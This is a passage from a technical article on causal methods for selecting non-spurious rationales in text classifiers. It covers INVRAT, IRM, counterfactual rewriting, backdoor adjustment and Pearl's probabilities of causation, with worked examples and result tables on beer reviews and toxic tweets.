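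Suppose the beers in the second environment smell better, so that 600 of 1,000 smell sentences are favourable instead of 500. Chang and colleagues assume that the smell sentence still agrees with the rating 90 per cent of the time, because it causes the rating. That gives 540 + 40 = 580 good ratings and 420 bad ones. The overall sentence also still matches the rating 90 per cent of the time, so it is favourable in 522 of the reviews with a good rating and 42 of those with a bad one. A favourable overall sentence now comes with a good rating in 522 of 564 reviews, or 92.6 per cent, and an unfavourable one comes with a bad rating in 378 of 436, or 86.7 per cent. Both figures were 90 per cent in the first environment. For the palate sentence they move to 91.2 and 88.3 per cent, and only for the smell sentence do they stay at 90.

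INVRAT turns this difference into a training signal with three networks. The selector chooses the rationale. One predictor, $f_i$, receives only the rationale, and another, $f_e$, receives the rationale and the name of the environment. Each predictor minimises its own cross-entropy loss, $\mathcal L_i$ or $\mathcal L_e$, while the selector minimises

$$\mathcal L_i+\lambda\,h(\mathcal L_i-\mathcal L_e)$$

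where $h$ is an increasing function such as $\max(0,t)$. If the selector picks the overall sentence, $f_e$ can use 90 per cent in one environment and 92.6 in the other, but $f_i$ has to settle on a value in between. The gap between their losses is the penalty. With the smell sentence, the name of the environment is useless and the gap closes.

The signal in this example is very weak. With two environments of equal size, knowing the environment removes less than 0.002 of the 0.47 bits of uncertainty that remain given the overall sentence. The overall sentence also predicts the pooled ratings slightly better than the smell sentence does, so the selector picks the smell sentence only if $\lambda$ is above about 1.

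Another problem is that the constraint does not exclude the overall sentence when the selector may keep two sentences. If the smell and overall sentences are both favourable, the rating is good with probability 0.81/0.82, or 98.8 per cent, in both environments. The pair therefore satisfies the constraint, and it has more mutual information with the label than the smell sentence alone. The constraint excludes the pair only if the environments also differ in how closely the overall sentence follows the rating. Chang and colleagues allow for such differences and prove that the smell sentence alone gives the lowest loss in the worst possible test environment. Their proof lets an adversary change every relation in the example except the one between the smell sentence and the rating.

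### Planted punctuation and unfiltered beer reviews

In the IMDB test with the planted comma or full stop, the two halves of the training reviews served as INVRAT's environments. The mark matched the label 90 per cent of the time in one half and 70 per cent in the other, so knowing the environment gives a predictor that sees only the mark an extra 0.047 bits of information about the label, nearly thirty times as much as in the beer example. INVRAT never selected the mark in the test reviews, while RNP selected it in 78 per cent of them. INVRAT's test accuracy was 87.05 per cent, about 15 points above RNP's.

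The conditions favoured the method, though, because the split followed the planted correlation exactly and Chang and colleagues tuned the method on validation reviews where the mark matched the label half the time. Someone whose only data contain the correlation would have no such validation set and would have to choose $\lambda$ another way.

The beer test is more realistic. It uses the same unfiltered reviews on which RNP did so badly for appearance. The first environment contains 5,000 reviews from the quarter of the data in which the other ratings best predict the target rating, and the second contains 5,000 from the next quarter. The validation reviews came from the half in which the other ratings predict the target worst. Each method had to select one passage of 10, 20 or 30 words. The table gives rationale F1 against the human annotations. "Complement predictor" is the three-network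 model of Yu and colleagues.

| Aspect and length | RNP | Complement predictor | INVRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, 10 words | 8.1 | 9.5 | 29.4 |
| Appearance, 20 words | 12.3 | 14.5 | 53.5 |
| Appearance, 30 words | 29.3 | 14.0 | 60.7 |
| Smell, 10 words | 20.3 | 32.6 | 32.4 |
| Smell, 20 words | 34.3 | 35.8 | 42.6 |
| Smell, 30 words | 48.0 | 39.7 | 53.8 |
| Palate, 10 words | 21.4 | 10.7 | 24.9 |
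| Palate, 20 words | 21.6 | 22.6 | 48.0 |
| Palate, 30 words | 24.5 | 28.2 | 33.9 |

INVRAT has the best score in eight of the nine rows, by a wide margin for appearance. Comparing accuracy alone would not have shown this. With 20 words selected for appearance, the model with the complement predictor was slightly more accurate than INVRAT on the validation reviews (82.6 against 81.3 per cent), but its precision was much lower (15.6 against 58.0 per cent).

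The palate results suggest some instability. INVRAT's recall fell from 52.8 to 46.9 per cent when it could select 30 words instead of 20, so it must have selected a different passage in some reviews. Chang and colleagues don't report how much the results varied over repeated runs, so it is hard to tell whether the drop was due to chance.

They also showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the selected words, with the rest of the review blanked out, and asked them to guess which aspect the model had been trained on. The workers guessed most accurately from INVRAT's selections at all three lengths. This directly tests whether a smell rationale is about smell, but a passage can be about smell without being the reason for the rating.

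### Toxic tweets

*Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (Chuang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) used INVRAT to make a classifier fairer. The data were 32,000 toxic and 54,000 harmless tweets. Classifiers trained on such data tend to flag harmless tweets that mention a minority or use African American English, because both are correlated with the toxic label.

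Nobody had annotated the tweets for these features, so Chuang and colleagues inferred the environments. For one version, they used a handmade word list to sort the tweets into four groups: those with inoffensive words for minorities, offensive words for minorities, other offensive words, or none of these. For the other, they used an existing dialect classifier to sort the tweets into African American, white-aligned, Hispanic and other English. The table gives the false positive rate (the share of harmless tweets that the model labels toxic), averaged over three runs.

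| Per cent | Inoffensive minority terms | Offensive minority terms | Other offensive words | African American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 8.4 | 81.0 | 63.4 | 16.9 |
| Listed words deleted | 18.3 | 78.6 | 61.7 | 18.7 |
| INVRAT, word-list environments | 3.4 | 76.2 | 61.1 | 19.6 |
| INVRAT, dialect environments | 3.4 | 71.4 | 57.9 | 14.0 |

Deleting the listed words more than doubled the error rate for inoffensive minority terms, while INVRAT cut it by more than half. Overall F1 fell only from 91.7 to 91.0, but on tweets with inoffensive minority terms it fell from 90.1 to about 86, so the model must miss more of the toxic tweets in that group. The word-list version also made the dialect bias worse, since removing one correlation does not remove another that the environments do not expose.

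Chuang and colleagues' printed examples are less encouraging as explanations. In several harmless tweets, the selector drops a swear word and keeps a verb such as "keeps", "blame" or "have", which hardly explains why the tweet is harmless. When a tweet is obviously harmless, the selector often keeps nothing and the predictor outputs "non-toxic". Chuang and colleagues think that harmless words predict the label too unreliably across environments to pass the constraint. But an empty selection that stands for a label is also a code between selector and predictor, like the hyphen in the beer reviews, and the invariance penalty does not prevent a code that works equally well in every environment.

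### Which shortcuts invariance can remove

A feature can become correlated with a label in several ways, and it is not obvious that invariance works for all of them. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested this for IRM classifiers. These read the full text and select no rationale, so the study bears on the invariance principle and not on INVRAT's selector. The training loss adds up over environments:

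$$\sum_e\left[\mathcal L_e(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal L_e(w f)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

The number $w$ scales the classifier's output scores, so changing it makes the classifier more or less confident. The penalty is zero if no small change in confidence would lower the loss in any environment. A classifier that relies on the sentence about a beer overall is overconfident in one environment and underconfident in the other, so its penalty is above zero.

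Grunenwald and colleagues created shortcuts in three ways: they inserted a token that depended on the label, inserted a token that depended on a hidden confounder of the label, and sampled the texts so that an existing feature matched the label too often. The shortcut's correlation with the label varied in strength between two training environments and was reversed in the test set. The table compares ordinary training with IRM on book reviews, news articles and film plots.

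| Test accuracy, per cent (ordinary / IRM) | Book reviews | News | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token depends on the label | 11.7 / 67.2 | 41.7 / 79.8 | 14.7 / 72.8 |
| Token depends on a confounder | 50.1 / 63.8 | 24.4 / 69.9 | 62.2 / 69.1 |
| Biased sampling | 54.4 / 72.1 | 75.6 / 83.6 | 20.9 / 70.1 |

IRM was better in all nine cases, so the origin of the correlation mattered less than whether its strength varied. When the two environments were identical, the correlation did not vary between them, and IRM behaved like ordinary training. Even small differences between environments helped, and larger ones generally helped more. However, IRM lost 2.2 to 11.7 points of accuracy on data where the shortcut still held.

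The method also worked on a naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in a corpus of 397,000 biographies. Grunenwald and colleagues resampled the corpus so that 99 per cent of the people in one environment and 80 per cent in the other had the gender typical of their profession, then reversed the pattern for the test. Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43.4 to 78.8 per cent. For attorneys and paralegals, whose biographies resemble each other, it rose from 8.4 to only 47.1 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

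Spurious words that carry meaning of their own are harder to remove. In another test, Morgan Freeman's name usually accompanied positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's negative ones. A misleading name lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy by 18.6 points. A strong penalty reduced this drop to 4.9 points, but accuracy over all test conditions fell from 73.9 to 70.4 per cent. With a weaker penalty, overall accuracy was 74.5 per cent, but a misleading name still caused a drop of 14.6 points. All these classifiers were linear layers on top of a frozen language model. Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge that larger trainable models may be able to satisfy the penalty while still using the shortcut.

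### Where the environments come from

In nearly all of these successes, the researchers knew which correlation they wanted to remove and built the environments for that purpose. Splitting the beer reviews required ratings of the other aspects, and splitting the tweets required a word list or a dialect classifier. Results have been weaker where environments came from natural divisions of the data. Grunenwald and colleagues cite work by Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) on judging whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when the environments were text genres, and more when they were designed to differ in the strength of a known bias.

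Chang and colleagues suggest the brand of beer as a natural environment, since some brands look better and others feel better in the mouth. Brand would be easy to obtain, but using it puts the central assumption at risk. If drinkers give a famous brand a higher smell rating for the same described smell, the smell sentence itself fails the invariance test. The split they used may have a similar problem. They put a review in the first environment when its smell rating is close to the one predicted from its other ratings. The split therefore depends on the label, and the smell sentence need not predict that label equally well in both groups.

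An example in *Invariant Rationalization* suggests that a program may be unable to find the environments by itself. In the first environment, swapping the smell sentence and the overall sentence leaves every probability unchanged. Any rule that splits those reviews by their statistics alone must treat the two sentences alike, so it cannot identify the overall sentence, rather than the smell sentence, as spurious. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023), which introduced the MCD criterion, cites a more general result by Lin and colleagues (2022) that it is nearly impossible to divide a dataset so that IRM eliminates every non-causal feature.

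### Rewriting the selected words

If too many reviews praise both smell and taste, one can add reviews that praise one but not the other. *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time* (Plyler, Green and Chi, 2022) produces such reviews without human writers.

1. They train an ordinary rationale model on the original reviews.
2. They train two language models to replace the words in its rationales, one to produce positive text and the other negative. The rationale model checks that the new label fits, and a further network tries to tell rewritten reviews from real ones.
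3. They rewrite the rationale in each review, flip the label and leave the other words alone.
4. They train a new rationale model on the original and rewritten reviews together.

In one beer review with a negative smell label, the first model selected text about a mild smell of grain, and the language model replaced it with text about caramel malt and toffee that "dominate the nose". The descriptions of the bottle, the colour and the taste now occur once with each label, so they no longer predict the label.

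This depends on the first model having selected the smell text. If it selected the taste text by mistake, the rewriting flips the taste, and the unchanged smell text now occurs with both labels. Plyler and colleagues calculate how many such mistakes the method can tolerate. With an error rate of $\alpha$, and with $X_1$ for the genuine text and $X_2$ for the spurious text, the probabilities in the enlarged dataset are

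$$P^a(Y\mid X_1)=\alpha P(Y)+(1-\alpha)P(Y\mid X_1)$$

$$P^a(Y\mid X_2)=(1-\alpha)P(Y)+\alpha P(Y\mid X_2)$$

Suppose that both texts originally predict the label with probability 0.9. If 20 per cent of the rewrites are wrong, the genuine text still predicts it with probability 0.82, and the spurious text with only 0.58. At an error rate of 50 per cent the two are tied again, and above that the spurious text is the better predictor. Rewriting needs to be more accurate when the spurious text is a weak predictor. If the spurious text is right only 60 per cent of the time, rewriting with a 10 per cent error rate reduces the genuine text's mutual information with the label by 0.12 bits, and the spurious text's by only 0.03 bits.

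Plyler and colleagues tested the method on beer reviews with and without Lei and colleagues' filtering, and had it select 10 per cent of the words. As a control, they also rewrote rationales without changing the label. The table gives precision averaged over six runs.

| Per cent | Original reviews | Rewritten, same label | Rewritten, opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, appearance | 56.3 | 41.0 | 67.8 |
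| Unfiltered, smell | 45.4 | 41.7 | 61.8 |
| Unfiltered, palate | 35.0 | 32.4 | 41.2 |
| Filtered, appearance | 86.9 | 82.0 | 82.8 |
| Filtered, smell | 79.7 | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| Filtered, palate | 46.4 | 66.0 | 67.8 |

On unfiltered reviews, the opposite-label rewrites helped for every aspect and the same-label rewrites helped for none, which supports the explanation that flipping the label breaks the correlation. But for palate in the filtered reviews, the same-label rewrites produced nearly all the gain. Results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations up to 17 points for the original method on unfiltered reviews. Plyler and colleagues report that some runs failed completely, mostly in the comparison methods, so part of the improvement comes from a lower risk of failure. On hotel reviews about location, precision rose from 26.1 to 39.8 per cent over nine runs.

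The calculation also assumes that the rewritten phrases resemble real ones, but Plyler and colleagues found that they were less varied than the text they replaced. This could introduce a new shortcut, though the network used to detect rewritten reviews should limit it.

Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *CREST*, use the rewritten texts as a guide for the selector as well as extra training data. A first rationale model marks up to 30 or 50 per cent of the words, and a language model fills the gaps to suit the opposite label. A new rationale model then trains on each original and its rewritten version as a pair, with the loss

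$$\mathcal L_f+\alpha\mathcal L_c+\lambda\big(\lVert z-z^*\rVert^2+\lVert\tilde z-\tilde z^*\rVert^2\big)$$

The first two terms are the prediction losses on the original and rewritten texts, and $\alpha$ is now a weight. The mask $z$ should resemble the first model's mask $z^*$. The mask $\tilde z$ for the rewritten text should cover the words that the language model changed, which $\tilde z^*$ records.

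On film reviews, a separate classifier agreed with the intended new label for 75.8 per cent of the rewrites at the 30 per cent limit and 93.2 per cent at the 50 per cent limit, compared with 93.4 per cent of human edits. Treviso and colleagues trained with the lower limit because the higher one changes much more of the text. Agreement with human annotations, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.673 to 0.690 for film reviews, a small and uncertain gain given standard deviations of 0.02. The improvement was clearer in how often rewriting the selected words changed the classifier's prediction, which rose from 81.2 to 86.4 per cent.

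CREST has even less protection than Plyler and colleagues' method if the first model selects the wrong words, because its loss explicitly trains the new selector to copy those words. Treviso and colleagues did not test CREST on data with a strong known shortcut, so the results give little evidence of whether it removes spurious words.

### Adjusting for a confounder

Yue, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Rationalization*, object that environments are hard to observe, and they try to remove the confounder's influence by calculation. In their example, a man punches another in a quarrel, tries to revive him and is charged with manslaughter. Intentional homicide is a more common charge, and descriptions of those cases usually contain words about violence and death. A selector trained on court cases may keep those words and drop the ones about negligence.

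Let $C$ be the confounder, here the background that influences which words appear in a case and which ones the selector keeps. The backdoor adjustment, a standard formula in causal inference, separates the effect of the text from that background:

$$P(R\mid do(X))=\sum_c P(R\mid X,c)\,P(c)$$

The notation $do(X)$ means setting the text by intervention. In ordinary conditional probability, the last factor would be $P(c\mid X)$, so a violent text would give more weight to the homicide background. The adjustment instead weights each background by how common it is overall.

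The formula is correct if $C$ is observed and accounts for all the confounding. It is not observed here, so Yue and colleagues use the set of labels in its place. They represent each label $i$ by a vector $c_i$ and compute the probability of keeping token $x_j$ as

$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_1 f(x_j)+W_2\sum_i\lambda_i c_i P(c_i)\Big)$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the encoded token, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned weights, and $\lambda_i$ measures how similar the token is to label $i$. They make the same adjustment in the predictor, because a preset share of words that exceeds the length of the true rationale forces the selector to add shortcut words. On palate reviews, the predictor's adjustment made little difference for short selections and helped increasingly as selections grew longer.

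Yue and colleagues trained on the unfiltered beer corpus, where positive labels for appearance outnumber negative ones by about 20 to 1. Averaged over selections of 10, 20 and 30 per cent, their F1 exceeded INVRAT's by 10.5 points for appearance, 14.0 for smell and 1.4 for palate. They did not have INVRAT's original data split, so the comparison partly depends on the environments they gave it. DARE, an earlier model without this adjustment, came within 1.1 to 5.4 points of their F1 in all nine comparisons, which suggests that much of the lead over INVRAT comes from something other than the adjustment.

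The weak point is that the method uses labels in place of the confounder. Yue and colleagues say that the confounder influences the labels, and adjusting for variables that a confounder influences generally removes only part of the confounding. In the beer reviews, a likely confounder is how much the drinker enjoyed the beer, which the labels "good smell" and "bad smell" record only roughly. The similarity $\lambda_i$ also depends on the token, so the text regains some influence over how much each label counts. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* makes the broader objection that confounders are seldom observable in the dataset. The F1 scores show that the adjusted model selects better words on this corpus, but they cannot show that removing the confounding is the reason.

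## Defining non-spuriousness and efficiency as probabilities of causation

Methods based on environments, rewritten texts or backdoor adjustment start from the misleading correlation and are designed to expose or weaken it. Zhang and colleagues start by defining a good rationale as one whose words determine the label, with none of them redundant. They measure both properties with probabilities that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed partly for use in law. A court usually finds for the plaintiff if it is more probable than not that the defendant's action caused the damage. In *Probabilities of causation*, Pearl (1999) defines that probability exactly and distinguishes it from a second one, because a cause can be necessary for its effect, sufficient for it, or both.

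### Necessary, sufficient, or both

Let $A=1$ if a text contains a given feature, such as a phrase of praise, and $A=0$ if it does not. Let $Y=1$ if the text's label is positive and $Y=0$ if it is negative. As before, $Y(A=a)$ is the label that would result from setting $A$ to $a$.

- The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that a positive text with the feature would have been negative without it.
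- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that a negative text without the feature would have been positive with it.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the probability that a text would be positive with the feature and negative without it, whether or not it actually contains the feature.

$$\mathrm{PN}=P\big(Y(A{=}0)=0\mid A=1,Y=1\big)$$

$$\mathrm{PS}=P\big(Y(A{=}1)=1\mid A=0,Y=0\big)$$

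$$\mathrm{PNS}=P\big(Y(A{=}1)=1,\;Y(A{=}0)=0\big)$$

Suppose that, out of 100 texts, 60 are positive only with the feature, 30 are positive either way and 10 are never positive. With the feature, 90 texts are positive, and 60 of them would turn negative without it, so PN is 60/90, or 0.67. Without the feature, 70 texts are negative, and 60 of them would turn positive with it, so PS is 60/70, or 0.86. PNS is the share of all texts that are positive with the feature and negative without it, which is 60/100, or 0.6. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) likewise describes PNS as the probability that a randomly chosen individual is a "responder".

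In real data, some texts contain the feature and others do not. If half of each group contains it, PN and PS stay the same, since 30 of 45 positive texts would lose their label and 30 of 35 negative ones would change theirs. Tian and Pearl (2000), in a later paper also called *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general relation between the three quantities:

$$\mathrm{PNS}=P(A{=}1,Y{=}1)\,\mathrm{PN}+P(A{=}0,Y{=}0)\,\mathrm{PS}$$

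Here that is 0.45 × 0.67 + 0.35 × 0.86, which again gives 0.6. The two weights add up to 0.8. The other 20 texts are either negative despite the feature or positive without it, so none of them can be a text that would be positive with the feature and negative without it. This is why PNS is lower than both PN and PS.

PN and PS also depend on which texts contain the feature. Suppose enthusiastic reviewers favour the phrase, so it appears in all 30 texts that are positive either way and in half of the others. Then 60 positive texts contain the phrase, but only 30 of them would not be positive without it, so PN falls to 0.5. PNS is still 0.6 because the phrase has the same effect on each text as before.

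We cannot sort real texts into these groups, because we observe each text's label only with the feature or only without it. Estimating the probabilities therefore requires assumptions, including one about the source of the randomness. In the example, each text has a fixed response and chance only determines which text we draw. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) studies causes whose effects remain random even when every relevant factor is known. If all 100 texts were alike, and each had a 90 per cent chance of a positive label with the feature and a 30 per cent chance without it, its formulas would give a PN of 0.7, a PS of 0.9 and a PNS of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The observable frequencies are the same in both cases, so we cannot use them to determine which set of values is right.

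Pearl argues that a good explanation needs both necessity and sufficiency. Necessity alone is not enough, because a fire would not have broken out without oxygen in the room, yet oxygen is a poor explanation of the fire. Sufficiency alone would rule out a shot from 1,000 metres as an explanation of someone's death, because such shots rarely hit anyone, but it would be absurd to leave out the shot when it did kill the person.

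### Dog faces, grass and legs

*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2022) applies these ideas to the features a neural network extracts from its input. Its main example is a set of images that people have labelled as showing a dog or not. The question is which features a network should use to predict the label.

The paper equates non-spuriousness with sufficiency. If we add a dog's face to an image without a dog, the label changes to "dog", so the face has a high probability of sufficiency (PS). Grass is common in photographs of dogs and may predict the label well, but adding it to an image without a dog does not change the label. Grass therefore has a low PS and is spurious.

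Wang and Jordan equate efficiency with necessity. In their simplified world, every dog has four legs, so counting legs adds no information once a network has detected the face. This makes the combined feature "dog face and four legs" inefficient. Removing one leg removes the combined feature, but the image still shows a dog. Removing the face would change the label, so the combined feature's probability of necessity (PN) depends on which part is removed. They average over the ways the feature can be absent, weighting each by how common it is.

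Sufficiency alone does not rule out every spurious feature. The combination "dog face and grass" has a high PS, since adding both to an image without a dog produces an image of a dog. The face makes the combination sufficient even though the grass is spurious, and only the test of necessity detects this. Similarly, a rationale that contains both the sentence about an ale's smell and some praise for its colour is sufficient because of the smell sentence, and the praise is surplus.

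Wang and Jordan therefore use PNS, the probability that adding the feature would turn the label on and removing it would turn the label off. To score a network on a whole dataset, they multiply together the PNS values of all the examples.

A set of features can have a high PNS even if one of them is useless. In another of Wang and Jordan's examples, the label depends on one number, $X_1$. The network extracts the features $Z_1$, which equals $X_1$, and $Z_2$, which is $Z_1$ plus a little noise. Together they have a high PNS, because $Z_2$ adds only a negligible amount of useless information. But $Z_2$ contributes nothing once $Z_1$ is known. They therefore also define a conditional PNS, in which one feature changes and the others stay fixed. $Z_2$ scores low on this measure.

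### Changing the mask and keeping the text

For Wang and Jordan, removing the grass means changing the pixels of the image. In the causal model of Zhang and colleagues, an intervention changes only the mask. For a text $x$ with the selection $z$ and the label $y$, they define

$$\mathrm{PS}=P\big(Y(Z{=}z)=y\mid Z\neq z,\,Y\neq y,\,X=x\big)$$

$$\mathrm{PN}=P\big(Y(Z{\neq}z)\neq y\mid Z=z,\,Y=y,\,X=x\big)$$

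$$\mathrm{PNS}=P\big(Y(Z{=}z)=y,\;Y(Z{\neq}z)\neq y\mid X=x\big)$$

These are Pearl's three probabilities of causation, with the mask as the cause and the text held constant. This is practical because it only requires masking a word such as "caramel" in an ale review, whereas rewriting methods must produce a fluent review of the same ale that doesn't mention caramel.

However, a drinker's rating does not depend on which words of the review the mask keeps, so the definitions describe the rating of an imagined reader who sees only those words. In practice, the method uses the trained predictor in place of this reader.

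The expression $Z\neq z$ also covers a great many masks. Zhang and colleagues count $2^r-1$ alternatives to a selection of $r$ tokens, which is 1,023 for ten tokens and more than a million for twenty. To avoid comparing them all, they adapt the conditional PNS to single tokens. The conditional probability of necessity and sufficiency (CPNS) of token $j$ is

$$\mathrm{CPNS}_j=P\big(Y(Z_j{=}z_j,Z_{-j}{=}z_{-j})=y,\;Y(Z_j{\neq}z_j,Z_{-j}{=}z_{-j})\neq y\mid X=x\big)$$

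where $Z_{-j}$ is the rest of the mask. For "caramel" in a favourable review, this is the probability that the smell label is "good" with the selection as it stands and "bad" if the mask drops "caramel" alone. A selection of ten tokens now needs only ten comparisons.

The score of the whole rationale is the geometric mean over the set $\mathbf r$ of selected tokens:

$$\mathrm{CPNS}=\prod_{j\in\mathbf r}\big(\mathrm{CPNS}_j\big)^{1/|\mathbf r|}$$

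Zhang and colleagues want the score to behave like a likelihood, which is a product of probabilities. But a plain product shrinks as more tokens are selected. If every token scores 0.8, the product is 0.33 for five tokens and 0.01 for twenty. The method selects a fixed share of each text, so longer reviews would score lower just because of their length. Taking the nth root of the product, where n is the number of selected tokens, removes this effect and gives 0.8 in both cases.

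The geometric mean also penalises a useless token much more than an ordinary average would. If four tokens score 0.9 and a fifth scores 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.72 and the geometric mean is 0.37. If the fifth scores 0, the whole rationale scores 0. This suits the aim of efficiency, but it means that one token wrongly scored 0 reduces an otherwise good rationale's score to 0.

Single-token scores can approximate the score of the whole selection only if the words do not interact much. Zhang and colleagues say there is a spillover effect when the joint effect of several words differs from the sum of their separate effects. They argue that the geometric mean approximates the score of the rationale if spillover is uniform across words, and equals it if there is none. The second claim seems too strong. Suppose that two words each raise the probability of the label by 0.4 and together raise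 it by 0.8, from 0.1 to 0.9, so there is no spillover. If keeping a word never counts against the label, each word has a CPNS of 0.4. The geometric mean is then also 0.4, because it measures the typical contribution of a word, but the PNS of keeping both words rather than neither is 0.8.

Zhang and colleagues tested the score on simulated data with three numbers in place of words. The first two numbers determined the label, and the third was a noisy copy of the first. They fitted a separate classifier to each combination of the numbers and estimated a lower bound on the score. On new data of the same kind, the two true causes predicted the label as accurately as all three numbers did, so only the score, which was highest for the two true causes, could rule out the copy. Three features are few enough to compare every combination, so the simulation tests the score itself and not a selector's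 ability to maximise it.

Wang and Jordan tie non-spuriousness to PS and efficiency to PN, but Zhang and colleagues also relate PN to spuriousness, writing that spurious rationales should have a low PS and non-spurious ones a high PN. This slight difference doesn't affect the method because CPNS combines the two requirements, but combining them means that a score of 0 has more than one possible explanation. For example, praise for the colour scores 0 because it has no influence on the smell label, while a second mention of a pleasant smell may score 0 because the first was enough.

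### Two good reasons that both score zero

Suppose a review contains the phrases "smells wonderful" and "a lovely aroma", each treated as one token for simplicity, and either is enough for a good-smell label. If the selector keeps only one phrase, dropping it leaves nothing to support the label, so that phrase has a CPNS of 1. But if it keeps both, dropping either one leaves the label unchanged, so both have a CPNS of 0.

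This follows from the meaning of necessity. Pearl says PN emphasises the absence of other processes that could sustain the effect, and here the other phrase could sustain the label. The near-copy in Wang and Jordan's example also scores low, but it does not cause the label. Both phrases in the review are real reasons for the label, so we cannot use the score to tell a second good reason from an irrelevant one.

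Going back to the whole selection helps only a little. The alternatives to keeping both phrases are dropping the first, dropping the second and dropping both. Only the last changes the label, so if all three count equally, the rationale has a PN of 1/3, even though it contains everything a reader needs and nothing irrelevant.

The problem can also arise with phrases that don't repeat each other. If a label requires any two of three favourable remarks, each remark scores 0 when the selector keeps all three, but 1 when it keeps only two. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their trained model, where the estimated score fell as the selection grew from 1 to 20 per cent of each beer review. They argue that changing one choice matters less when more of the other words are known. Redundancy of this kind probably accounts for part of the drop, though longer selections may also contain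 weaker words. The researchers advise comparing different methods' scores only at the same selection length.

Whether a duplicate phrase should score 0 depends on the purpose of the rationale. If the aim is the shortest adequate explanation, one phrase is enough, and the score rightly favours keeping one over keeping both. However, it does not indicate which one to keep, and a procedure that dropped every token with a score of 0 at the same time would delete both phrases and leave the label unexplained. If the aim is a complete list of the evidence, the score is unsuitable. In the tests on beer reviews, a selector that keeps only one of two sentences about the smell therefore loses recall.

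### Necessary but not sufficient

Joshi, Pan and He (2022) raise a different difficulty in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* Much of their evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the first sentence describes a differential that compounds to a hefty sum, and the second states that it will not grow. The label is "contradiction", and the word "not" is necessary because nobody could tell without it. But an example in slides for the AKBC conference shows that the word is far from sufficient: "I don't love dogs" contradicts "I love dogs", while "I don't love cats" does not.

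Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a word as 1 − PS, averaged over the contexts where it might occur. They then use PN to distinguish two kinds of spurious word. Adding or removing the name "Spielberg" in a film review doesn't change the sentiment, so its PN and PS are both low and the word is irrelevant. The word "not" has a low PS but a high PN, and even a perfect model has to use it. Joshi and colleagues concede that their definition is strict, since context can alter the effect of almost any word, and suggest treating a word as non-spurious in practice if its PS is high.

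To estimate PN, they had a language model replace the feature with other text that fitted the sentence, then labelled the new sentences themselves. PN was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between the two sentences and 0 for punctuation. They used only 20 examples, so the difference between 0.8 and 0.7 means little, but both are clearly higher than the value for punctuation. These values are averages, and whether a feature is necessary depends on the context. "Not" is unnecessary when a happy woman in the first sentence angrily remarks "This will not work!" in the second. The title "Titanic" is usually irrelevant to the sentiment of a review, but it becomes necessary when a reviewer writes that another film was on a similar level.

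A necessary feature can have a low PS. In *Sufficient Causes*, Pearl (2019) assumes that a fire needs both a match and oxygen, so the two are equally necessary. The PS of striking a match is approximately the probability that oxygen is present, which is close to 1. The PS of oxygen is approximately the probability that someone strikes a match, which is very low. Similarly, the PS of "not" depends on how often the surrounding text would produce the label if a negation were added, so the same word can have a different PS in another dataset.

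This matters for any method that tries to remove spurious words. When Joshi and colleagues erased information about the irrelevant punctuation from a trained classifier's internal representation, accuracy changed little, but erasing information about word overlap lowered it considerably. A selector that avoided every word with a low PS would likewise discard "not".

Another of their examples reveals a weakness in PS. The inputs are sequences of symbols, and the label is 1 if either the first two symbols match or the symbol 2 occurs somewhere in the sequence, but not both. Joshi and colleagues treat the presence of the 2 as a spurious feature with a high PN, because removing it flips the label. But adding a 2 without changing the first two symbols also flips the label, so every sequence with no 2 and the label 0 would get the label 1. This makes PS equal to 1 and the spuriousness 0 by their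 own definition, even though a sequence containing a 2 can have either label. PS does not reflect this because it is calculated only from cases that start with the opposite label. PNS is calculated from all cases, and is 0.5 if the first two symbols match in half of the sequences.

CPNS handles negation better than a score for isolated words, because it holds the rest of the selection fixed. Suppose a review calls a beer "not good", and the imagined reader gives a negative label with probability 0.95 after reading "not good", 0.05 after "good" alone, and 0.5 after "not" alone or nothing at all. If adding either word to the other never counts against the negative label, "not" scores 0.90 and "good" scores 0.45, so the geometric mean is 0.64. The score therefore favours the pair, but a selector that has selected neither word gains nothing by adding just one, because "not" alone leaves the probability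 at 0.5 and "good" alone lowers it to 0.05.

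## What must be assumed to estimate the causal score

The scores for "not good" came from subtracting one label probability from another, which is correct only if keeping a word never counts against the label. Without a condition like this, even unlimited data could not determine CPNS. Zhang and colleagues state three assumptions under which the subtraction gives the exact score, and prove that it still gives a lower bound if one of the three fails.

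### Two populations that produce the same data

Because we never observe the same text both with and without a feature, different values of PNS can fit the same data. The table compares the earlier population of 100 texts with another in which ten texts are positive only without the feature.

| Number of texts | No reverse responders | Ten reverse responders |
|---|---|---|
| Positive only with the feature | 60 | 70 |
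| Positive either way | 30 | 20 |
| Never positive | 10 | 0 |
| Positive only without the feature | 0 | 10 |
| Total positive with the feature | 90 | 90 |
| Total positive without the feature | 30 | 30 |
| PNS | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Both populations have a positive rate of 0.9 with the feature and 0.3 without it. Even an experiment that added the feature to a random half of the texts would produce these two rates in both populations, so we could not use it to determine which PNS is right.

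The rates do limit the possible values. Tian and Pearl divide a population into eight groups, according to whether a case has the feature and what its label would be with and without it. They then search for the group sizes that fit the observed rates and give the smallest or largest PNS. If nothing confounds the feature and the label, the result is

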